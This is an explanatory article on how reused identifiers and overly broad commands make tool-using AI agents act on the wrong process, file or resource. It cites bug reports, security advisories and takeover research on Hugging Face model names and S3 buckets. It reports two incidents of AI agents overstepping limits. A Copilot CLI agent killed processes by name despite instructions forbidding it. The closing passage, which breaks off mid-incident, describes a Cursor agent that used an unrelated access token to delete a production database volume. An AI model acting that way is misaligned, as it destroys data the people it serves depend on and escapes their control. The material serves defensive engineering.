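# Identifier reuse and wrong-target actions by tool-using AI agents

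## How an agent picks out the things it acts on

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, the *runtime*, which can run commands, edit files or change records in a database. The model only produces text. To stop a program or delete a record, it writes an identifier for the object, such as a process number, a file path or a record ID. The runtime sends this to an operating system or an online service, which performs the operation on whatever the identifier refers to at that moment. Usually that is the object the agent had been working with. But computers reuse many identifiers once the original objects are gone, so a command that was correct earlier can later succeed on a different object.

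An *identifier* is text or a number used to pick out an object. The object is an *instance*, one particular thing with its own beginning and end. An identifier can outlast its instance. *Identifier reuse* occurs when a system then assigns that identifier to a new instance.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model, with a description of its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual loop. The runtime sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured block containing a tool's name and arguments. The runtime carries out the operation with those arguments and sends the output back in a new request, along with the conversation so far. The loop repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool call,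 normally because it has finished. For a few tools, such as web search, the model still only requests the operation, but Anthropic's own servers carry it out.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a web application. The agent starts a development server, a program that serves the unfinished application on the developer's own machine, and the command prints the server's process ID, 4182. The runtime copies that output into the conversation. From then on, the agent can identify the server only by that number in the transcript. After an hour of editing files and running tests, the agent finishes the repair and writes the command `kill 4182` to stop the server.

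Before that text can have any effect, the model has to produce the digits, which it generates from the conversation rather than reading them from a variable as a program would. It can get them wrong. In a run reproduced in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a model read the identifier `cites_filtered_v3` from one tool and submitted `cset_filtered_61` to another. Suppose the digits are right here. The runtime passes the line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. According to the Linux manual's *kill(1)*, the command by default sends a signal named TERM, which ordinarily terminates the process that receives it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then receives the process number as an integer. According to the manual's *kill(2)*, the kernel sends the signal to the process that has this number, if the sender has permission, and returns zero. If no process has the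 number, the call fails with an error.

The kernel receives only a process ID and a signal, neither of which identifies the development server. If the server has crashed and Linux has since given its process ID, 4182, to the developer's database, the signal goes to the database. The call still returns zero, and the transcript shows what looks like a clean shutdown.

### Names and their bindings

The vocabulary for this is much older than language models. Saltzer (1978), in *Naming and Binding of Objects*, explains that an object can refer to another by name, instead of containing a copy, so that the other object can be shared. If two programs each hold a copy of a table of stock prices, the copies will differ as soon as one program updates its own. Programs that hold the table's name instead will both reach the current table, but they have to look it up when they use it.

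A name has a meaning only within a particular set of pairings between names and objects. Saltzer calls this set a context, but *namespace* is clearer here because writers on language models use "context" for the text given to the model. The number 4182 identifies one process on the developer's laptop, a different one on a rented machine, and perhaps none inside a container, an isolated environment with its own process numbers. A *binding* pairs an identifier with an instance in a namespace, and resolving an identifier means following its binding to the instance. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) instead uses "binding" to mean choosing which Alex a user means by "email Alex". An agent can make that choice correctly and still act on the wrong instance because an identifier was reused.

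Saltzer distinguishes namespaces that never have to reuse names from limited ones, which have so few names that the system must reuse them. Process numbers are limited in this way. He also lists "unstable bindings", which change unpredictably between the definition of a name and its use, as a persistent problem in naming. His example is the file catalog, now called a directory. Because users can delete and change the names in it, nobody can guarantee that a name written down earlier will still lead to the desired object, and the agent's note of 4182 has the same weakness.

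A little notation makes the failure precise. Fix a namespace, and write b(n, t) for the instance that identifier n denotes at time t. At some times n denotes nothing, and b(n, t) then has no value. Let t1 be the time from which the agent's knowledge of n dates, and t2 the time at which the system resolves n in order to act. A *wrong-target action by reuse* occurs when the agent meant b(n, t1), the operation takes effect on b(n, t2), and

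b(n, t1) ≠ b(n, t2).

In the example, n is 4182, b(n, t1) is the development server and b(n, t2) is the database. If the server had crashed and no other process had taken its number, b(n, t2) would have no value and the agent would get a harmless, even useful, error. The damage occurs only if a new process takes the number before t2. The kernel looks up the number at t2, after the model writes the command. If the runtime holds the command for twenty minutes until a person approves it, the interval between t1 and t2 includes those minutes.

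The definition depends on what the agent meant, which is sometimes less clear than in the server example, where nobody who wants to stop a development server means the database. A developer who says "free port 3000" wants the agent to stop whatever program is using that network port, so it doesn't matter if the program changes between t1 and t2. Similarly, a path such as `logs/latest` names a role, and the agent should act on whatever currently fills it. Files are harder because many text editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. The file system then has a new instance under the old path, but the developer would say it is the same document. Whether the instance or the document matters depends on the task and cannot be determined from the notation.

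Some tools add a second namespace on top of the first. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* lets an agent start a server and receive a job ID, which the agent can later pass to another tool to stop the job. The transcript then contains a job ID instead of a process number, and the toolset has to find the matching job. Saltzer's account also covers this arrangement, in which a higher-level name may lead to a lower-level one that the system must then resolve. Job IDs may well help, because whoever writes the toolset can decide whether they ever recur. But two bindings must now stay correct, the one from job ID to process and whatever reference to the process the toolset holds underneath.

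### Sameness, content and permission

Before an agent acts on an item it noted earlier, one can ask whether the item is still the same instance, whether it still has the same content, and whether the agent is allowed to take that action on it. People confuse these questions because the answer to all three is usually yes, but a check that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

Recent work on stale information in agents mostly concerns content. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) points out that a tool's output is a snapshot, which stays in the conversation while the thing it describes keeps changing. In the paper's example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets the free-shipping threshold at 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. The paper calls an observation stale if it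 remains in the model's context but no longer matches what a fresh reading of the same resource would return.

They also built a test of 40 question-answering tasks in which the files change immediately after the agent reads them. With no countermeasure, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files did not change. Because the test forces a change in every task, it measures what models do with stale text, not how often text goes stale in practice.

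That definition relies on the phrase "the same resource", so it presupposes an answer to the first question. In the implementation for files, the resource is a path and its version is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. Suppose a build step deletes an empty log file and another job creates a new empty log file at the same path. The new file is a different instance with an identical fingerprint. This doesn't matter to an agent that only reads the log, but an agent that was about to delete the first job's log will delete the second job's instead. The reverse is just as common. When a colleague edits a configuration file in place, its content changes but it remains the same instance.

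Saltzer's contrast between copies and names helps explain why outdated contents and changed bindings both occur in one transcript. The agent holds a file's text as a copy, which can go out of date. It can hold a running process only by name, and the system can bind that name to something else. A fresh reading updates the copy, but it reveals a changed binding only if it includes something that distinguishes the new instance from the old one.

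Linux also checks permission before delivering a signal. According to the Linux manual, an unprivileged sender must, roughly, run under the same user account as the target process. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the check allows it to signal both the development server and the developer's database. The check would stop the agent only if 4182 had been reassigned to another user's process. Checking first whether 4182 exists wouldn't help either. Signal 0 triggers the existence and permission checks without delivering anything, but the database would pass both.

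Zhang (2026) argues for a related separation in *Agent libOS*, a design for a runtime that controls what long-lived agents may do. A model should not gain the right to affect an object just because it can see a tool or knows the object's identifier. Zhang assumes that an attacker may already know file paths, object identifiers and checkpoint names, and puts the permission check at the point where the runtime accesses the resource. This protects against an agent that tries to act on resources it has no permission to use. It would not prevent the error in the example, where the agent is allowed to stop the developer's processes but picks the wrong one.

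### Why agents are more exposed than ordinary programs

Ordinary programs can make this mistake too. For decades, long-running services have written their process numbers to files so that other programs can stop them later, and these files survive a crash of the service, as a transcript does. Still, a typical script that starts a server and stops it at the end is fairly safe. It keeps the number in a variable that disappears when the script ends, and it can learn from the operating system that its child process has exited. An agent's transcript has none of these safeguards, and it accumulates identifiers of every kind (ports, paths, ticket numbers, record IDs) in whatever order the tools returned them.

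An agent may act on an identifier long after recording it. According to Anthropic, sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code, keep running while the user is away, and the user can come back to them later. A process ID noted in the morning may therefore still be in use that evening or the next day. Zhang describes agents that save their state, resume after a failure and start new copies of themselves from the saved state. If the developer's machine restarts in the meantime, every process in the transcript is gone, but the transcript still contains process ID 4182. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists caches, recovery systems and resumed sessions among the ways a genuine tool result can outlive the situation that produced it.

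A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many runtimes shorten a conversation as it approaches the limit, a step known as compaction. Anthropic offers automatic summaries so that a long task can continue past the limit. UK AISI's *Compaction* lists methods for Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, including having a model write a summary and removing old tool results.

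OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings*, the documentation of an agent runtime, describes an audit that checks whether a summary has kept exact identifiers and requests a corrected version if it has not. The audit is on by default in one mode. If the permitted attempts run out, the runtime keeps the best summary it has and warns the user that identifiers may have been lost. This guards against garbled or missing text, but the documentation describes no step that looks up whether the identifiers still refer to anything. The better the audit works, the more reliably an identifier that is no longer valid reaches the later stages of a task. It may arrive without the output that showed when the agent obtained it (in the notation above, n survives and t1 is lost). A summary that reads "development server running, process 4182" was true when the model wrote it, but it will say the same thing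 for the rest of the session, even if the process exits.

The process ID 4182 looks the same after the server dies, and the runtime usually doesn't mark it as out of date. Liu and colleagues found that a mark alone would be a weak remedy, at least for content. In one version of their test, the runtime told the models only which file had changed, and the three models still got between 9 and 17 of the 40 answers wrong. A model that receives no warning about 4182 has even less information. It can run another command to check which process now has that ID, but it has to think of doing so, and the ID can be reassigned between the check and the signal.

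## How process numbers, file names and other identifiers come to be reused

How soon a system reuses an identifier depends on the order in which it assigns identifiers and how many it has available. Linux process numbers illustrate both factors, and they have already caused problems in two AI agent runtimes.

### How Linux gives out process numbers

Linux gives each new process the next number after the last one issued, skipping any still in use. When the count reaches a limit called `pid_max`, it "wraps back to a minimum PID value" and counts up again, according to Sysctl Explorer's *pid_max*. The manual page *proc_sys_kernel(5)* gives the default limit as 32,768, which an administrator can raise to 2^22 (4,194,304) on a 64-bit machine. Threads, the parallel strands of execution inside a process, use numbers from the same supply.

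The limit on process numbers varies between machines. In the forum thread *Why kernel.pid_max = 4194304 on my system?*, one user had a limit of 4,194,304, the highest possible on a 64-bit computer, without having set it, while another, on openSUSE Tumbleweed, still had 32,768. Anyone can read the current value from the file `/proc/sys/kernel/pid_max`, which is safer than assuming one.

The limit matters because it sets the length of a lap. Let N be the limit and r the number of processes and threads that the machine starts each second, so that one lap takes about N/r seconds. A large software build can reach 50 a second, since it may start a compiler for every source file. With the default limit, a lap then takes

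32,768 / 50 ≈ 655 seconds, or about 11 minutes,

and with the highest limit

4,194,304 / 50 ≈ 83,886 seconds, or about 23 hours.

On a lightly used machine that starts one process a second, the same two cycles through the process numbers take about nine hours and about seven weeks. An agent that runs builds and test suites all day helps make r large.

The kernel assigns process numbers by counting up to a limit and starting over, and the count does not restart when a process exits. Suppose the development server gets 4182 at 9:00 on a machine with the default limit and 50 new processes a second. The count returns to 4182 at about 9:11, 9:22 and 9:33, and the kernel skips the number each time if the server is still running. If the server crashes at 9:30, a new process can get 4182 about three minutes later. Depending on when a process exits, its number can be reused almost immediately or only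 after a full cycle of the count, which takes about 11 minutes here.

Reuse causes harm only if the new process with number 4182 is still running when the agent writes `kill 4182`. Often it has already exited, because most processes on a busy machine are short-lived. The risk can be roughly estimated as the share of numbers in use. With 500 processes running, a stale number chosen at random would belong to one of them about 1.5% of the time under the default limit, and about 0.01% of the time under the highest. This assumes that the running processes are spread evenly over the range and that the numbering has wrapped around at least once. The estimate is an upper bound for an agent without administrator rights, which can signal only its own user's processes. The risk is small for a single command, but it recurs with every stale number that an agent or a clean-up script tries to kill.

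### Why a finished child keeps its number

A process keeps its number for a time after it ends. According to *wait(2)*, the kernel keeps a small record of a finished child process, containing its number, exit status and resource use, until the parent process collects this information with a system call from the `wait` family. Unix programmers call a child in this state a zombie. It no longer runs, but the kernel does not give its number to another process, so that the parent can still use the number to ask how the child ended.

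This gives the parent a guarantee that no other program has. Until the parent collects the exit status, the number can refer only to its own child, whether running or exited, so a signal sent to that number cannot reach an unrelated process.

This helps an agent only if its runtime is the parent and delays collecting the exit status. Many runtimes instead run each command in a new shell, so when the agent starts a server in the background, the server's parent is a shell that soon exits. Linux then makes `init`, the first process on the system, the server's new parent, unless a closer ancestor is set up to adopt orphans. `init` collects exit statuses automatically, so when the server crashes, 4182 is free again within moments. A parent also gives up the guarantee if it explicitly ignores the signal sent when a child ends, because its children then never become zombies.

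Even a parent can lose the guarantee if it collects a child's exit status too early. A bug report describes this problem in *os*, the Go programming language's standard package for starting and stopping processes. Programs often start a child, wait for it in one thread and kill it from another if it takes too long. The killing thread first checked that the child was still running and then sent the signal. If the child exited between those steps, the waiting thread could collect its status, Linux could give its number to a new process, and the signal would go to the new process.

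One contributor regarded this as the programmer's responsibility, because any check inside the library could be out of date before the signal was sent. But the library is the parent process, so the developers could delay collecting the child's process ID. In their first fix, the waiting thread detects that the child has exited, marks it as finished, and lets any signal already under way complete before collecting the ID. This keeps the ID reserved while a signal might still be using it. The developers added no test, reasoning that any plausible one would have to start enough processes to recycle all the process IDs. Where Linux provides process file descriptors, a later version of the library uses them. The kernel ties each descriptor to one process, so the order of collecting and signalling no longer matters.

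The Go race lasted a tiny fraction of a second, against hours for a number in an agent's transcript.

### What a restart does to the numbering

While a machine stays running, the system cannot reuse a process number until the counter wraps around. After a restart, numbers can repeat sooner because numbering begins again from low values.

Containers make restarts frequent. Each process-number namespace keeps its own count, and Emelyanov (2012), in *sysctl*, gave sufficiently privileged programs a way to set it, so that tools that save and restore running programs could create a process with a chosen number, normally the one it had before. An ordinary container restart also reuses numbers, though nobody intends it to. The old namespace disappears, the new one starts at 1, and the container's start-up script launches the same few programs in the same order. The number 37 may well belong to the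 same program today as it did yesterday, or to one launched just before or after it.

A stale process number is more likely to match a running process in a freshly restarted container than on the host. The host has 32,768 or more possible numbers, most of them unused at any moment. In a freshly restarted container with forty processes, every number from 1 to about 40 has a good chance of being in use, and the numbers recorded before the restart come from the same low range. Those old numbers remain in any file kept on storage that outlives the container.

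OpenClaw, the agent runtime whose compaction audit preserves identifiers, had this problem repeatedly. Its gateway, the long-running program that connects the agent to the outside, writes its process number to a lock file to prevent a second gateway from starting beside it. Clawdbot's *fix: handle PID recycling in container gateway lock*, written before the project was renamed, describes how this check failed in containers on Docker and the hosting service Fly.io. After a restart, a different process could receive the old gateway's number. The new gateway read the number from the lock file, found that a process with that number existed, treated it as another gateway and exited. The container then restarted the gateway, and the same failure recurred.

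The locks on session files had the same weakness. A session file records an agent's conversation, and the runtime locks it so that two processes don't write to it at once. The runtime used to treat a lock as valid if a process with the recorded number was running and the lock was not too old. If the process holding the lock had died and a container had given its number to another process, the dead process still appeared to hold the lock, and writers had to wait or fail with an error. Kobayashi's *fix(sessions): harden recycled PID lock recovery follow-up*, which OpenClaw adopted in March 2026, adds the holder's start time to the lock, so a new process with the same number no longer matches. Locks from older versions lack the start time, so the runtime still checks only their process number and age.

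Another change, OpenClaw's *sessions: reclaim orphan self-pid lock files*, deals with an extreme form of the same problem, in which the restarted program receives the process number recorded in the old lock. When it checks whether the lock's holder is alive, it finds its own process.

### Wrong kills on record

In the OpenClaw cases, a program treated a dead process as still running because a new process had the same number. A worse outcome is for a program to send a signal to the unrelated process that now has the number, and there are several reports of this in ordinary software.

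Red Hat's *killproc() kills an unexpected process in the case of PID reuse* describes a fault in `killproc`, a function that start-up scripts in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 and 5 used to stop services. If a service was slow to stop after the first signal asking it to exit, another process could take its number during the wait, and `killproc` would kill that process. In *Powercycle kill by PID might try to kill the wrong process*, Abrahams of MongoDB reported a similar fault in a tool for testing the company's database. Developers had seen it mainly on Windows, which allocates process numbers differently, so the lap calculation for Linux does not apply there.

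Podman, a program for running containers, lets a user run extra commands inside an existing container and records their process numbers. Ivchenko reports in *Podman may kill another processes instead of exec sessions* that when Podman removes a container, it kills any process that has one of these numbers, without checking that the number still belongs to one of the extra commands. Ivchenko once saw the removal command kill itself because Linux had given it one of the old numbers. It died halfway and left a damaged database, so the container could not be removed or replaced by another with the same name. Ivchenko's company was running its own version, split off from Podman long before, but he thought the current code had the same flaw. He called such problems "quite uncommon" but said that they do happen in large clusters, which fits the estimate above, since an event that is rare on one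 machine happens regularly across thousands.

Polden's *Improper container state, stale exec sessions and PID wrapping* describes a container that Podman could neither stop nor remove. Process numbers had wrapped around, and a reused number made a finished command look as if it were still running.

Often there is no proof that a reused identifier caused a failure. A user of the cluster software Hadoop reported to Apache, the foundation that maintains it, that Hadoop could send a signal to a process number from an old file after the job had finished. The user's NodeManager, the program that supervises jobs on each machine, had died unexpectedly, and the user thought this could be why. That explanation is possible, but nothing in the report confirms it.

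*Fix stale pid reaper* (Overstreet, 2026), a patch to a program that gives a Claude-based agent long-term memory, contains the clearest account involving an AI agent. The program starts background processes that look for stored memories relevant to the conversation. Each process leaves a small file named after its process number, and before starting another, the program checks whether the old one is still running by sending signal 0 to that number. On 7 April 2026, one of these processes had died and an unrelated process had taken its number. The check therefore succeeded, as if the old process were still running. Every later attempt to start a new one ended with the message "already running", and the agent received no memories for the entire session.

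Overstreet's patch, written the next morning, reads the command line of the process that now has the number. Unless the command line contains "claude" or "poc-memory", the program deletes the old file and carries on. This rules out most unrelated processes, but a second Claude session on the same machine would still pass, because the check identifies the kind of program and not the particular running copy. The same routine also kills processes that have exceeded a time limit, so a reused number there could have made it kill the wrong process, which could have done more harm than losing a session's memories.

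Both agent cases, Overstreet's memory program and OpenClaw's locks, blocked work but did not kill an unrelated process. In both, the ordinary code around the model made the mistake by relying on a number in a file, and the model was not involved. There seems to be no public report of an AI agent killing an unrelated process because of a recycled number.

Some developers do take precautions against the reuse of process numbers. Commit messages on Coveralls, a service that tracks how much of a program its tests exercise, describe an agent runtime that keeps the numbers of recently ended processes for only 15 minutes, so that a later clean-up does not kill another project's process. powder-nomad's *process management* documents a bot that runs coding agents and has a start-up check much like Overstreet's. The bot reads the command line of each agent left over from its previous run before stopping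 it. devtool-mcp's *Orphan Process Cleanup Implementation* comes close to the development server example. The tool saves the process numbers of development servers and test runners to disk, because servers that survive a crash of the tool keep occupying ports until somebody stops them. In the first two cases the developers had plainly thought of the danger, though their precautions are not evidence of how often it arises.

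The lack of reported wrong kills is also weak evidence that they don't happen. A wrong kill looks like a clean shutdown in the transcript, while a database or an editor stops for no visible reason. Connecting the two would require a record of which process had the number at the time, and few developers' machines keep one.

### Paths, ports and other local identifiers

File paths are not assigned from a counter, so a program can reuse a path as soon as the file there is deleted. A path can also switch directly from one file to another in two ways. Many editors save by renaming a new file over the old one. A program can also redirect a symbolic link, a small file that contains the path of another. For example, a deployment script may keep a link named `current` that leads to `releases/41`, and switch it to `releases/42` when the new version is ready. If an agent inspects `current/config` before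 the switch and deletes it afterwards, it deletes the live configuration of release 42, having inspected only that of release 41.

Any directory in a path can change in the same way, and every path beneath it then leads to different files. In a coding agent's ordinary work, this happens whenever the developer switches to another branch in Git, the version-control system. Git replaces the files that differ between the two branches but keeps the same paths. An agent that resumes its edits after the switch writes them into the other branch's files.

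Besides a path, a file has an inode number, which the file system uses to find the file's data and attributes. The number stays the same when the file is renamed, and it usually differs between an old file and a new one at the same path. But ext4, a common Linux file system, can give a deleted file's inode number to a file created soon afterwards, whereas Btrfs counts upward and in practice doesn't repeat them. An unchanged inode number is therefore good evidence that the file is the same one only if something has prevented reuse. Keeping the file open does this, because the file system cannot free an inode while a process has the file open, much as a zombie process keeps its process number.

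File descriptors are reused the fastest. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a small integer, the descriptor, to use for reading and writing. Unix requires this to be the lowest number free in that process, so a program that closes descriptor 5 and opens another file will usually get 5 again. This causes a classic bug in multithreaded programs. One thread closes descriptor 5, another thread opens a file and receives 5, and the first thread then closes 5 again by mistake, which closes the second thread's file. A model seldom writes descriptor numbers, but the runtime beneath it uses them constantly.

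A port number identifies where a program accepts network connections. A program usually asks for a particular port, such as 3000, and gets it if nothing else is listening there. After a server stops, its port may be free at once or only after a minute or so, depending on leftover connections and the options the next program sets. Many development tools take 3001 if 3000 is busy, so two projects can swap ports if the developer starts them in a different order. An agent that then sends a "reset the test database" request to port 3000 resets the wrong project's data.

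To free a port, an agent often looks up the process currently holding it and kills that process. A reply to zhaoxi2000 in *IDE bug. Agent is waiting sandbox response?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, mentions agents running `lsof | xargs kill -9`, which lists processes with open files or connections and passes the result to `kill`. Reuse of a process number is unlikely to cause an error here, because the signal follows the lookup almost immediately. However, the command may still kill a process the user wanted to keep.

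Container names, like paths, can be reused. Docker allows only one container with a given name at a time, but removing that container frees the name, and tools that rebuild a container after a configuration change deliberately give the replacement the same name. Docker also gives each container a long random ID, so the replacement's ID is different. Whether record IDs are reused depends on the database. SQLite, a small database built into many applications, by default numbers a new row one higher than the largest number in the table. If an agent's latest record is number 812 and somebody deletes it, the next record also gets 812.

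| Identifier | Who assigns it | How soon it can return | What marks the new instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux process number | The kernel, counting upward | When the count comes round; at once after a container restart | The process's start time |
| File path | Whoever creates, renames or links a file | Immediately | The inode number, if it has not been reused as well |
| Inode number | The file system | Immediately on some file systems, practically never on others | A generation counter, where the file system keeps one |
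| File descriptor | The kernel, choosing the lowest free number | At the next file the program opens | Nothing in the number; the program can query the open file |
| Network port | The program that asks for it, or the kernel | At once, or after about a minute | The process now listening |
| Container name | The user or a tool | Once the old container is gone | The container's ID |
| SQLite row number, by default | The database | At the next insertion, if the deleted row had the highest number | Nothing, unless the table has its own column for it |

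Every system in the table could have used identifiers that never need to be reused. The directory that contains `pid_max` also contains a file, described in *proc_sys_kernel(5)*, that produces a new random 128-bit identifier each time a program reads it. At that length, an accidental repeat is too unlikely to worry about. Process numbers remain short largely because decades of software were written for short numbers and because people have to type them.

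### Names that a stranger can register

On a developer's own machine, identifiers can be reused without anyone intending it. An attacker, however, may deliberately take over an abandoned public name because programs still use it. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because once the owner gives up the name, the service offers it to the next person who asks. Requests from old code then go to the new owner.

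*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how model names can be reused on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Programs download a model from the site by a name that combines its author and its title. If an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name and create a model with the old title. Programs that request the original model then receive the replacement.

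The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguish two cases. In the first, the author deletes the account along with its models. Downloads then fail with a "not found" error until someone re-registers the name, so users could at least notice the problem during that time. In the second, the author transfers the models to a new account, for example after a company takeover, and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect. In the earlier notation, b(n, t) has no value for a while in the first case, but changes from one model to another without a gap in the second.

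Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered Hugging Face models for direct deployment, including some that Google still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those author names, uploaded a model under the old title with code that opened a connection back to their own server, and had Vertex AI deploy it. This gave them access to the container hosting the model, which had limited access within Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the endpoint serving the model. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts had disappeared and stopped offering these for deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects whose code refers to models that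 someone could re-register, but they give no evidence that criminals had exploited any of them.

Storage names can be reused too. Amazon's S3 service keeps files in "buckets", whose names form part of public web addresses. Once the owner deletes a bucket, another customer can create one with the same name. Researchers at the security firm watchTowr looked for references to deleted buckets that governments, large companies and open-source projects seemed to have used (*8 Million Requests Later*, 2025). They found about 150, registered them for a little over 400 dollars including the cost of logging, and recorded who requested which files.

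In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including requests for software updates, unsigned programs for Windows, Linux and macOS, virtual machine images, and templates for setting up cloud infrastructure. Some came from government and military networks, banks and large corporations. A 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, linked to one of the buckets as the place to download a patch. A stranger could have put any file there under the patch's name. CISA removed the link before the research was published, and Amazon took over the buckets so that nobody else could claim them.

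The number of machines an attacker could have taken over is lower than eight million, because one computer may ask for an update many times, automatic crawlers follow old links, and some software checks a signature before installing a download. The unsigned programs among the requests had no such protection, but the researchers did not serve harmful files, so they could not find out how many requests would have ended in an infection. The experiment still shows that old names stay in use on a large scale long after their owners have left. The problem extends to software packages. The security newsletter tl;dr sec lists research on how attackers can take over deleted projects on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

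Neither study tested an AI agent, and there is little evidence about agents in particular. Unlike older software, though, a language model can supply names from its training data. An agent that writes code to download a model or package may therefore use a name it hasn't read during the task. In that case t1, the time its knowledge of the name dates from, is months or years before the session began, and rereading the transcript would not reveal that the author has since deleted the account.

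### What a content digest can and cannot fix

Saraf and Balassiano's first recommendation is to request a specific version of a model by its commit identifier. A commit is a recorded state of all the files in a Git repository, and Git computes its identifier from the content of those files and the commit's earlier history. The identifier is therefore a *content digest*, a value that anyone can recompute from the same data and that changes if any byte changes.

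To use this defence, a developer examines a model, finds it satisfactory and records its name and full commit identifier. If the model's author later deletes the account and an attacker takes over the name, the program still requests the recorded commit under that name. The attacker cannot create that commit from different files, because finding other content with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. The request therefore fails unless the attacker has copied the original repository, in which case the program downloads the original, harmless files.

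Other systems use digests in the same way. Docker can fetch an image by a digest of its content instead of by a tag such as `latest`, which the publisher can reassign to a different image. Package managers for Python and JavaScript can record a digest for each package and refuse a download that doesn't match. A runtime can impose such a rule on an agent without relying on the model's memory, as long as the agent can't rewrite the file that holds the recorded digests.

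A digest must be computed while the rightful owner still controls the name. If an agent first computes it after a takeover, the agent will pin the attacker's version. Pinning to a digest also blocks wanted updates, including security fixes, until someone approves a new digest. Saraf and Balassiano suggest additionally keeping a checked copy in storage that the user controls, which removes the dependence on the public name.

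The larger limitation is that a digest identifies content rather than a particular instance, so the two empty log files have the same digest. A running database has no stable content to take a digest of. A correct digest also doesn't prevent an agent from uploading a backup to a bucket that now belongs to someone else, so the agent or its runtime needs to check who owns the destination.

Digests also don't help with package names that a model has made up. Language models sometimes write code that installs a nonexistent package with a plausible name. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and wait for someone to install it. For the attacker, this is much like taking over an abandoned name, but there was no earlier package, so b(n, t1) never had a value and nothing has been reused. Nobody could have recorded the digest of a good version, because none existed.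 A list of approved packages can stop the attack, as can a person who checks where the name came from before the runtime installs anything.

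## Wrong-target actions that have other causes

An AI agent can act on the wrong target even when every identifier keeps its meaning. It may use a pattern that matches more than it intended, misjudge what an identifier covers, rely on an incorrect list of what belongs to what, or pick the wrong object. The best-known accounts of AI agents destroying the wrong thing do not involve recycled identifiers.

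One way to distinguish these errors from reuse is to ask whether the same command would have hit the right target immediately after the agent got its information. `kill 4182` would have stopped the development server then, and it stops the database now only because the database has since been given that process ID. In most of the cases below, the command would have been just as wrong earlier.

### A pattern that matches too much

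When the system applies a pattern, it selects every instance that matches at that moment. The operation goes wrong if they include anything the agent didn't mean to act on. Programs the agent doesn't know about can start matching at any time, so a pattern that is harmless on one machine may do damage on a busier one.

OpenClaw had this fault until February 2026. To clean up leftover processes, its command-line program searched the whole machine and killed processes that matched a pattern, "without verifying they were owned by the current OpenClaw process", according to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-JFV4-H8MC-JCP8* (2026). The security company Miggo traces the fault to two routines. One ran `pkill -f`, which compares the pattern with each process's entire command line. The other searched a process list for matching suspended processes without checking which program had started them.

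Without administrator rights, OpenClaw could kill only processes under its own user account, so Miggo overstates the danger when it adds that `pkill -f` kills a matching process whichever user started it. The processes most at risk were probably other copies of OpenClaw or of the tools it runs. The advisory mentions no actual loss, and OSV's *CVE-2026-27486* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, gives the fault a medium severity of 4.3 out of 10.

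The cleanup took its process numbers from the current list of processes, and each number belonged to the process that had matched, so this was not a case of reuse. The advisory's title refers to an "Unvalidated PID Kill", which sounds like reuse, but NVD's record, *CVE-2026-27486*, more accurately classes the weakness as "Unverified Ownership".

Since version 2026.2.14, the cleanup signals a process only if its parent is the running copy of OpenClaw. The developers also changed the matching so that it no longer accepts partial words. If OpenClaw crashes, the processes it leaves behind get a new parent, so the next copy's cleanup will not signal them. These leftover processes can waste memory, but that is usually a smaller problem than killing a process somebody is using.

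A related advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-3298-56P6-RPW2* (2026), covers CVE-2026-35667 and calls it an incomplete fix for the earlier fault, but it concerns how OpenClaw ended a process, not which process it ended. The `!stop` chat command sent KILL, a signal that no process can catch, without first sending TERM to let the process save its work. The advisory's demonstration used a script that writes a file when it receives TERM. The code behind `!stop` and a newer routine elsewhere in OpenClaw both targeted the right process, but the `!stop` code killed the script before it could write the file, while the newer routine let it finish.

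The newer routine sends TERM, waits three seconds by default, and then sends KILL if a process group with the same number still exists. Another group could in principle take the number during the wait, as happened with Red Hat's `killproc`, so this routine is slightly more exposed to reuse than one that sends KILL immediately. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026) rates the `!stop` fault at 6.1, but on a different version of the severity scale, so the score is not evidence that this fault was worse than the pattern fault.

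Developers wrote the faulty code in both OpenClaw cases, but models also write overly broad patterns. An agent in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, needed to stop part of a .NET application on Windows before rebuilding it. Its command also matched the Copilot process that was running the agent, so the agent ended its own session. Copilot's standing instructions already forbade killing processes by name. Afterwards the model saw only a message that a tool had been interrupted, not that its own command was the reason. The bug report is written in the first person as the agent, so a model may well have written it, and its account of the cause may be unreliable.

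People recommend similar commands to each other. In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply suggests `pkill -f "npm.*dev"` for servers that keep running after their terminal has closed. The pattern matches any command line that contains "npm" with "dev" anywhere after it. This works well with one project open, but it stops all three servers if three projects are open.

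### An identifier that reaches further than the agent believed

An agent can have the right identifier for an object and be wrong about how much depends on that object. This seems to have happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working in the staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The request contained the ID of a storage volume that held the production database, the one customers used.

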